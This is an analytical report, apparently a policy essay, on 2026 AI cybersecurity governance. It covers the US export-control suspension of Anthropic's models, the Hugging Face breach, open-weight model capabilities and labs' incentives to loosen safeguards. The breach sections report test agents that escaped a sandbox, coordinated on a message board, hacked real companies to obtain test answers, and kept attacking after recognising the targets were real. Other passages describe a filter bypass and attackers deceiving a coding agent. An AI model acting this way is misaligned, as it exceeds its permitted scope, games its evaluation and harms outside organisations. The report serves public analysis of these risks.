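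Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd therefore have more reason to worry about having too many reports to sort than about losing researchers. Their customers, who once paid mainly for access to many hunters, may soon pay more for someone to discard false and duplicate reports before their own engineers see them. XBOW hopes to sell the same service with its validators.

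## Washington's control over who could use Mythos

Access to Mythos was most valuable in the first few months, and Anthropic didn't decide alone who got it. In April 2026 the company planned to add about 70 organisations to the 50 or so already in Project Glasswing, and the White House objected. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, an unnamed official said that more users meant more chances of misuse, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work with the model. Anthropic told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*). It announced no expansion until 2 June, when it added about 150 more organisations.

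### From an objection to an order

Also on 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A lab that takes part gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and works with the government to choose those partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones the framework covers. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

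Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models that Anthropic had released that week. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred foreign nationals from accessing Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.

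The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to do security work its filters should have blocked. Anthropic says the researchers essentially asked the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Fable found several vulnerabilities and wrote a demonstration exploit for one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders can't weigh its evidence against Anthropic's tests. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, a senior official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate before it turned to export controls.

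After two weeks of talks, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The letter was dated 26 June, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

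| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated for the rest |

### A new use of export law

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on such controls, identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries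 such as China and Russia.

Both grounds look stretched. When a tester in Toronto sends Mythos some code and gets back a list of flaws, the model itself never leaves the data centre. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, provided that no technology or source code changed hands. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, but the June letter treated the tester's access as an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person, including Canadians.

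An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers another theory, that each of a model's answers could be a controlled technology if someone needs it to develop another controlled item. But the letter named the models rather than their answers, and didn't say which controlled items they might help develop.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Because the government lifted the controls within three weeks, the courts may never settle the main question. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the directive had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

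### The conditions and the current rules

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to its most capable models and computing power for official tests.

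The voluntary framework is not public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised it in August but not released it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said in mid-October that it was still unknown which models the framework covers and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

Critics on both the left and the right of American politics call the result a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cites the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had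 reached the same conclusion by 26 June. The description fits, because a lab that has seen the government shut down a competitor's product will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request.

The review also delays access when it is most valuable. If a lab expects its best hacking model to stay ahead of competitors for two or three months, a full 30-day review takes up a third to a half of that time. A review that delayed every lab equally would do each of them less harm.

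### The government as regulator and customer

The NSA was already using Mythos when the White House objected to the expansion. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and other officials feared that more users would limit the government's access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. If Anthropic's capacity were fixed and shared equally, going from 50 organisations to 120 would leave each of the original users with about two fifths of its previous share. Any large customer would have good reason to resist such a cut, but most can't make a supplier turn other customers away.

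The NSA is in an especially awkward position because, under the executive order, it decides which models the framework covers, and it belongs to a government that gets those models before other partners do. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers have limited ability to challenge a decision, because the record is classified and there is no defined standard. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so some flaws may be useful to it until they are fixed. There is no public sign that this has influenced its judgement of any model, but the test is secret, so outsiders would find this hard to check.

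The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was fighting Anthropic in court at the same time. Anthropic won't let customers use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wants to use them for "all lawful purposes". In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually keeps for foreign adversaries, and told contractors to remove Claude from their military work. Other agencies kept pursuing Mythos. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that the Energy and Treasury departments wanted to use it to find weaknesses in the power grid and the banks. One official claimed that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models. The lawsuit was still open in July.

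This history makes the June directive harder to judge. The Amazon report may simply have alarmed officials. But when the same government is fighting a company in court, negotiating to use its models and deciding whether they can stay on sale, the company can't easily tell which official decisions are about safety.

### What customers lost and rivals gained

The suspension probably did little direct damage to security products. Mythos 5 had been out for three days, too little time for a vendor to build much on it. Fable 5 was on general sale, but its filters already blocked most hacking work, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

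Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that businesses that had built the models into their daily work had to stop mid-task. Their continuity plans covered supplier failures but not legal bans on supply. More than 100 executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked Lutnick to lift the ban, complaining that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) also quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, who warned that a nationality rule would split security teams that include foreign engineers. The June clearance dealt with this for approved partners by covering their foreign employees.

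Mosk's figures suggest that the large software makers recovered quickly, since Microsoft and Google disclosed several times as many flaws a month over the summer as they had before April. Specialists that test web applications could also fall back on GPT-5.5, which was about as good at that work as Mythos Preview, but teams building exploits for hardened browsers had no comparable substitute.

OpenAI had two weeks to win customers from Anthropic, with GPT-5.5 on sale and Anthropic's two newest models switched off. There don't seem to be any published figures on how many customers switched. That chance ended when the government partly cleared Mythos 5 and held back GPT-5.6 on the same day. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for permission to launch GPT-5.6 fully.

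The GPT-5.6 delay is arguably the more important warning for specialist vendors. XBOW can switch between American labs, but that gives it little protection from a government that can restrict them all. Horizon3 is less exposed because its attack steps are fixed. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) predicted that Chinese developers would benefit if the restrictions continued, because buyers abroad would want a supplier that Washington can't cut off.

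### Defenders outside the United States

The partial clearance in June covered only American organisations, so it did not cover NATO or the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which had both reportedly joined Glasswing earlier that month. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare Washington's control over Mythos with its control over GPS. The United States once degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. European governments, though American allies, still paid for their own system, Galileo. Russia and China also developed alternatives, and together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Similarly, a government that depends on Mythos to defend its power grid may want a national model even if it trusts the current administration.

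A national model would be very hard to keep up to date. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models multiplies by two to three and a half each year. At that rate, a country that matched today's best model would have to spend between eight and 43 times as much to match the best one three years later. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper forms of independence, such as running models on domestic computers, sharing resources with neighbours and negotiating guarantees of access. For most countries, a guarantee of several months' notice would probably be worth more than a national model that is two years behind, although the history of GPS suggests that allies would not fully trust such a guarantee.

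Poorer countries have even fewer options. In *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, Gorsky (2026) argues that African defenders can neither build nor obtain the strongest models. Africa has 18% of the world's people but under 1% of its data-centre capacity, and almost 600 million Africans have no electricity. African AI start-ups raised about $14 million in the second quarter of 2025, out of $47.3 billion worldwide. Gorsky concludes that only agreements with organisations that already have the technology could help within the six to 12 months that Anthropic expected its lead to last.

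Gorsky says that no African organisation belongs to Glasswing, which is hard to verify because Anthropic hasn't named most of the members. Organisations outside Glasswing still get some of the benefits. When Microsoft uses Mythos to find a flaw in Windows, a bank in Nairobi that installs the update gets the same fix as one in New York. Such updates don't help with software that only African companies use, or with shared passwords and forgotten permissions inside a particular network. For those problems, somebody has to run Mythos locally, and Gorsky counts fewer than 300,000 cybersecurity professionals in Africa.

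### The risk of arming attackers

The White House had a reasonable argument against giving many more organisations access to Mythos. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's coding agent to try to spy on roughly 30 organisations. The attackers falsely told the agent that it was testing defences, and it did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, but Mythos is far stronger than the models available then.

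Every approved organisation is also another place where access can leak. A small group of unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. If, for illustration, each approved organisation had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 39% with 50 organisations and about 70% with 120. Anthropic can close a stolen account once it notices, so one leak needn't be a disaster, but the officials were right that the danger grows as more organisations get access.

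A tool that speeds up attacks doesn't necessarily make them succeed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 for a full attempt, but that their activity was fairly easy to detect. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Keeping Mythos away from defenders would leave many of those weaknesses in place.

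The danger to defenders justifies vetting the users of Mythos 5, which works without the cybersecurity filters. It is a weaker reason for withdrawing Fable 5 over a bypass that, according to Anthropic, gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Nationality is also a poor test of intent, because the directive barred a Canadian engineer repairing Google's software but would not by itself have barred an American criminal.

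### Whether the process favoured anyone

The 100 or so approved American organisations benefited most clearly, since they got Mythos 5 back while foreign partners waited. They were also better off than the rest of the roughly 200 Glasswing members. The government published no criteria, so a security vendor that wasn't approved couldn't know whether it had been rejected or overlooked.

There is less evidence that the government favoured one lab over another. It restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI, although it treated Anthropic more harshly by removing products already on sale. Amazon's role invites suspicion because its researchers' report led to the order and it sells a security agent of its own, but it also lost business in the shutdown because it sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model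 while approving a competitor's. There is no proof that this has happened, but the current process would make it hard to detect. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Government that labs would end up competing to please regulators instead of customers.

The Atlantic Council proposes that the government publish which capabilities trigger a review, what severity justifies an order, what notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Before suspending a widely used model, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence supported it.

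The expiry date would have made no difference in June, because the controls lasted only 18 days. A severity threshold might have changed the outcome. Anthropic has proposed scoring a bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon method would score close to zero for added ability. The government could have asked for a better filter while leaving the models on sale. But a lab shouldn't both write the scale and supply the evidence, so the Atlantic Council's suggestion that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation do the evaluation makes sense.

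Requiring proof of ongoing harm seems too strict. If somebody found a way to unlock everything Mythos can do, officials would need to act before any hospital lost its systems. A rule could let officials issue an order immediately and require the evidence within two days. Publishing every detail of the test would help labs train models to score just below the limit, so some test questions should stay secret.

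Such a rule would help foreign customers less than American ones. Washington could still cut them off under a published standard, and a hospital in Lyon would have little say in what the standard contained. But if the standard specified what would trigger a cutoff and required advance notice, the hospital's security vendor could at least arrange a second supplier before losing the first.

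## The Hugging Face breach and the turn to open-weight models

No government or lab can cut a customer off from a model the customer has already downloaded. In July 2026 the model-hosting company Hugging Face investigated a break-in by intruders that turned out to be OpenAI's AI agents. It first tried hosted models, but their providers blocked its requests, so it used a Chinese model it had downloaded.

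### What OpenAI's agents reached

OpenAI was running the ExploitGym test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a stronger research model that it never meant to release. To measure their full ability, it had reduced both models' refusals and left off the filters that protect its public products (OpenAI, 2026). The agents were supposed to stay in a sealed environment, but they got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

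The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. They took full control of at least one machine, gained administrator-level access to a group of connected machines and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also used login details already exposed online to enter four accounts on other services.

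Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had changed the public models or datasets on its site (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). For outsiders, this is the most important finding, because a tampered model could have spread the attack to everyone who downloaded it.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, when the language models it uses to sort through security alerts linked several signals that pointed to a break-in. It had stopped the intrusion by 16 July, when it published its account without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its research systems on 19 July, and a day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which helped the companies realise they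 were probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent messaging others and saw agents getting online without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over a service in the test environment, and shut it down. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

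OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had shared an improvised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as an extreme form of cheating on a test. It later found that its models can become over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around ExploitGym when they run with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. A security team that runs a model in its own harness doesn't automatically get the same protection, so it depends more on the isolation and review that OpenAI now recommends to Daybreak customers.

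### Similar incidents at other labs

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The test instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left a connection open.

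The three models behaved differently when they found evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database, recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then mistakenly concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real.

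Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because no model had to break out of anything. That seems a fair account of the open connection, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued, and a customer's scope depends on the agent stopping in this situation.

The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Hugging Face's quick detection may therefore be unusual.

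Irregular also tests models for Meta. In August Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular called it the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Google knew in July about three cases of its own but revealed them only in September, when the Wall Street Journal asked. In a report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Google said its model had done no harm and had ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real.

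Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by AISI, a government institute that had deliberately given it internet access.

### Why the filters stopped the defender

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first sent them to leading commercial models, which it hasn't named. The requests contained real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards blocked them. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

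Suppose an intruder in the bicycle chain's network runs a command to copy the customer database, and it fails. The chain's security engineer finds the command in the log, pastes it into a hosted model and asks what it does and why it failed. The intruder can paste the same command and ask the same question. A filter that receives only the text can't distinguish the two requests, however well the lab has trained it, so the lab has to answer both or neither.

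Which is better depends on who sends such requests and how much harm an answer could do. If 99 of every 100 people who submit attack logs are defenders, blocking everyone stops one attacker and 99 defenders. An identity check gives the lab information that the text doesn't contain. If the check admits 95% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers, the lab will serve about 940 defenders for each attacker. (These rates are illustrative, and no lab seems to have published real ones.)

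A lab could also filter the model's answers instead of users' requests. Describing an intruder's command would reveal little to the intruder, who already has it, but correcting the command would help them. A filter that allowed descriptions and blocked corrections would have let Hugging Face do much of its work. The two overlap, though, because an explanation of why a command failed provides most of what is needed to correct it.

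Identity checks mainly help companies that apply before they need access. OpenAI had run its trusted access programme since February, but it added Hugging Face only after the breach. The main intrusion lasted from a Saturday to a Monday. Anthropic now aims to answer defenders' applications in two days, so a company that applied when it discovered an intruder could still be waiting for an answer during most of an attack that long.

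The checks also miss anyone who uses an approved organisation's access. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview in April through the systems of one of Anthropic's vendors, according to VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, which cites Bloomberg. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's own, and no vetting by OpenAI would have excluded OpenAI itself.

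To analyze an attack with a lab's model, even a fully vetted defender has to send its logs to another company, and those logs often contain working passwords. With GLM-5.2, no credentials or attack data left Hugging Face's systems. Labs can fix a filter that is too strict, but open-weight models will keep this advantage as long as labs keep their models on their own computers.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

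The best public measurements come from AISI, which compares each open-weight model with the closed models it matches and counts the months between their releases. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. The last row below comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026.

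| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated company networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Three new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months |

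The Beijing company Moonshot AI did not publish the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro until November, about five months after the release of Mythos 5. Anyone who wanted to run Kimi K3.1 Pro privately had to wait until then.

The new networks have stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that on the easiest of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, the results show only that the two models are roughly level. Neither completed the attack on the hardest network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had. None of the networks had human defenders.

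Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of AISI's tasks, and the testers didn't have to modify or trick it. Each successful attack cost about $42. AISI gave no comparable cost for Mythos 5.

The lag may be longer for building exploits. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an earlier model, Kimi K3, on ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws. CAISI (2026) reports a score of 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the highest level, whereas the best closed models did on about 20 flaws. On AISI's older 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

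The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, might explain the weak hacking results. This is plausible because American labs' public models block most hacking work and so provide few hacking answers to copy. But Moonshot had largely fixed the weakness on networks by October, whatever the cause. AISI hasn't said how Moonshot's newer model does on browser exploits, so a tester who builds them may still find the restricted models well ahead.

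AISI also compared prices. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was far larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. A 100-million-token attack on the 32-step network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far as GLM-5.2.

The money saved by using GLM-5.2 instead of Opus hardly matters to a company in Hugging Face's position. If each of the 17,000 events took 500 tokens and the agents read every one ten times, they would process 85 million tokens. At the rates in AISI's long test, that would cost about $39 with GLM-5.2 and $72 with Opus. Those rates are the developers' advertised prices for models on their own servers. A company that wants to keep its data private has to pay for powerful computers to run the model itself, and they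 may sit idle until the next incident. Price matters much more to a vendor that makes thousands of attempts a day, and XBOW already includes GLM-5.2 in its tests.

The open-weight models also limit what the labs can charge for restricted access. Anthropic predicted in June that other companies would match its best model within six to 12 months, and on AISI's networks one of them did so in about five. A testing firm that can't get into Anthropic's Red Team tier can now download a model about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking networks. The labs can still charge for the advantage their newest models have over it, but they have to keep releasing better ones to maintain that advantage.

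### Attackers and American companies as users

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

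The statement is evidence against a relaxed view of either open-weight or restricted models, since attackers are using both. It doesn't give the number of attacks involving each, and the best-documented cases don't settle this either. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 was using Claude, and OpenAI's closed models attacked Hugging Face. In July the security company Sysdig described what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, doesn't say which model was used.

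The National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027. If AISI's range of four to seven months holds, that would happen between April and July.

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were building on Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The chairmen called this a security risk that would take years to undo, according to The Record's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models instead. Under such a restriction, specialist vendors with federal customers could no longer treat GLM-5.2 or Kimi as a backup for federal work.

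Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that a Chinese model could contain a hidden backdoor and that such models undercut American ones, but argues that a general ban would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had already failed it. That overstates the problem somewhat, because Hugging Face could have joined OpenAI's programme beforehand, and a weaker open model from another country might have been good enough to read logs. Still, the example supports the chairmen's narrower proposal over a general ban. Running a model privately keeps a company's data in-house but doesn't reveal a backdoor, so caution makes most sense where a model can change important systems, rather than where it reads logs of past events, as GLM-5.2 did.

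### What each side needs to be true

David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, took the breach as proof that American labs restrict their models too much. Forlini quotes him as writing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models "handle without issue". Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms software security. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure, writing that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

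Sacks's rule works only if Chinese models can do the task in question. They could read attack logs in July, so the filters that stopped Hugging Face kept little from attackers and delayed a defender. At that point Kimi K3 couldn't build a complete exploit for any of the 41 browser flaws, so the same rule would have left American labs free to restrict that work. Applied consistently, the rule would have labs loosen their filters task by task as open-weight models catch up, and would allow them to tighten filters where open models are still behind. Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to break encryption, which fits the rule if no open model is as good at it.

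Sacks's argument also depends on attackers downloading a model when they can't use a hosted one. Capable groups probably do. Less skilled criminals may not be able to run a very large model themselves, but they can rent one from a hosting company, so this obstacle is small and shrinking.

Delangue's position holds only if defenders gain more from downloadable models than attackers do. Hugging Face is a favourable example because it has its own servers and staff who know how to run large models. Its business also depends on open models. The bicycle chain has neither the servers nor the staff. It could avoid the labs' filters by renting GLM-5.2 from a host, but it would still have to send its logs outside its own systems.

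AISI argues for keeping the months-long lag between closed and open models, which it describes as time for defenders to prepare. It also points out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Excessive restriction is easier to undo, because a lab can correct an overly strict filter as soon as an organization like Hugging Face complains.

That argument holds only if defenders finish their repairs before the lag runs out. In Mosk's study, the large firms with Mythos typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative. A lag of four to seven months, or about 120 to 210 days, leaves users 10 to 100 days to install the fix. By November, volunteer projects had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. So the lag is long enough to help Microsoft or Google, and customers who update promptly, but too short for much of the open-source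 software they also rely on. Defenders also need the strong models during those months, but individuals and most companies couldn't apply to use Mythos directly until October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was about to appear or already out.

The two sides also disagree, mostly implicitly, about whether American restrictions affect how long the lag lasts. If Chinese developers reach each level of capability through their own research, the filters on Claude and GPT only determine which defenders benefit in the meantime, and the labs should give access to as many defenders as they can vet. If the developers learn partly from American models' answers, as The Decoder suggests, blocking hacking answers for the general public also delays the open-weight versions. Kimi K3's poor exploit scores fit the second possibility, but the quick arrival of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that any delay is short.

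## Whether rivalry has weakened the labs' safeguards

If Claude refuses a tester's request, the tester can try OpenAI's models, and if those also refuse, the tester can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. A lab that is stricter than its competitors therefore risks losing business. This could lead the labs to weaken their safeguards one after another, even if all of them would rather keep them strong.

### Why loosening can pay

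Suppose two labs sell models to security teams, and each earns $50 million a year from this work while both keep strict safeguards. If one lab loosens its safeguards, its customers get fewer refusals, and $20 million of business moves to it from the other lab. It also has more accidents and misuse, which cost it $10 million a year in investigations and legal bills. The table uses these illustrative figures to show what each lab would earn, in millions of dollars.

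| | Lab B stays strict | Lab B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A stays strict** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 30, B earns 60 |
| **Lab A loosens** | A earns 60, B earns 30 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

Loosening raises A's earnings by $10 million whatever B does, from $50 million to $60 million if B stays strict and from $30 million to $40 million if B loosens. The same is true for B, so both loosen and earn $40 million each, when they could have earned $50 million each by staying strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table also leaves out victims' losses. If one lab's loosening causes $40 million of harm and the lab pays for only $10 million, companies like Hugging Face bear the other $30 million.

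In this example a lab gains by loosening whenever the new business is worth more than the costs it has to bear, so anything that changes either number can change the result:

| Change to the example | New business from loosening | Costs the lab bears | Gain or loss from loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| Customers worth $15 million prefer the stricter lab | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Victims recover all their losses from the lab | 20 | 40 | −20 |
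| A shared rule adds a $25 million fine | 20 | 35 | −15 |

Customer demand protects some safeguards better than others. A bank will notice if a lab's agent attacks the wrong server, so it has a reason to pay for an agent that stays within scope. It has much less reason to care whether the same lab would help a criminal attack somebody else. Liability covers harm to outsiders, but only if the victim can trace the attack, and Hugging Face didn't know at first whose agents had broken in. A shared rule works only if it binds everyone. If the fine applied to lab A alone, A would stay strict and earn 30, while B would loosen its safeguards and earn 60.

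Safeguards also cost money to run. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing. A competitor without such monitoring would avoid that expense.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also make safeguards stronger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the example, engineers choosing an employer would push labs towards stronger safeguards, as the cautious customers would. This evidence is one executive's recollection, though, and Amodei accepts that there is also commercial pressure to weaken safeguards.

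Stricter safeguards aren't always safer. The filters that stopped Hugging Face from reading its own attack logs protected very few people, and a lab that loosens such a filter because a competitor has done so may be correcting a mistake. Rivalry has weakened a lab's safeguards only if it has led the lab to refuse less in a way that makes serious harm more likely.

### What the labs have promised

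The safety frameworks of the three largest American labs all take competitors into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

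The public announcement condition is useful because it would let outsiders see when OpenAI had used the clause. The other conditions would restrain OpenAI less than they seem to. Once a careless competitor has released a dangerous model, criminals can use it, so OpenAI could argue, perhaps correctly, that relaxing its own rules would add little risk. If the competitor's filters stopped 60% of harmful requests and OpenAI's stopped 90%, OpenAI could drop to 65% and still be more protective, so the least careful lab would be setting the standard for everyone.

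Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can run without filters, arguably already meets the condition for using the clause. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any adjustment, but it can also lower its standards without invoking the clause, because its own leaders decide when they have "sufficiently minimized" a risk. According to Axios, OpenAI is still rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, so it isn't yet clear whether the clause will survive or the four conditions will get stricter.

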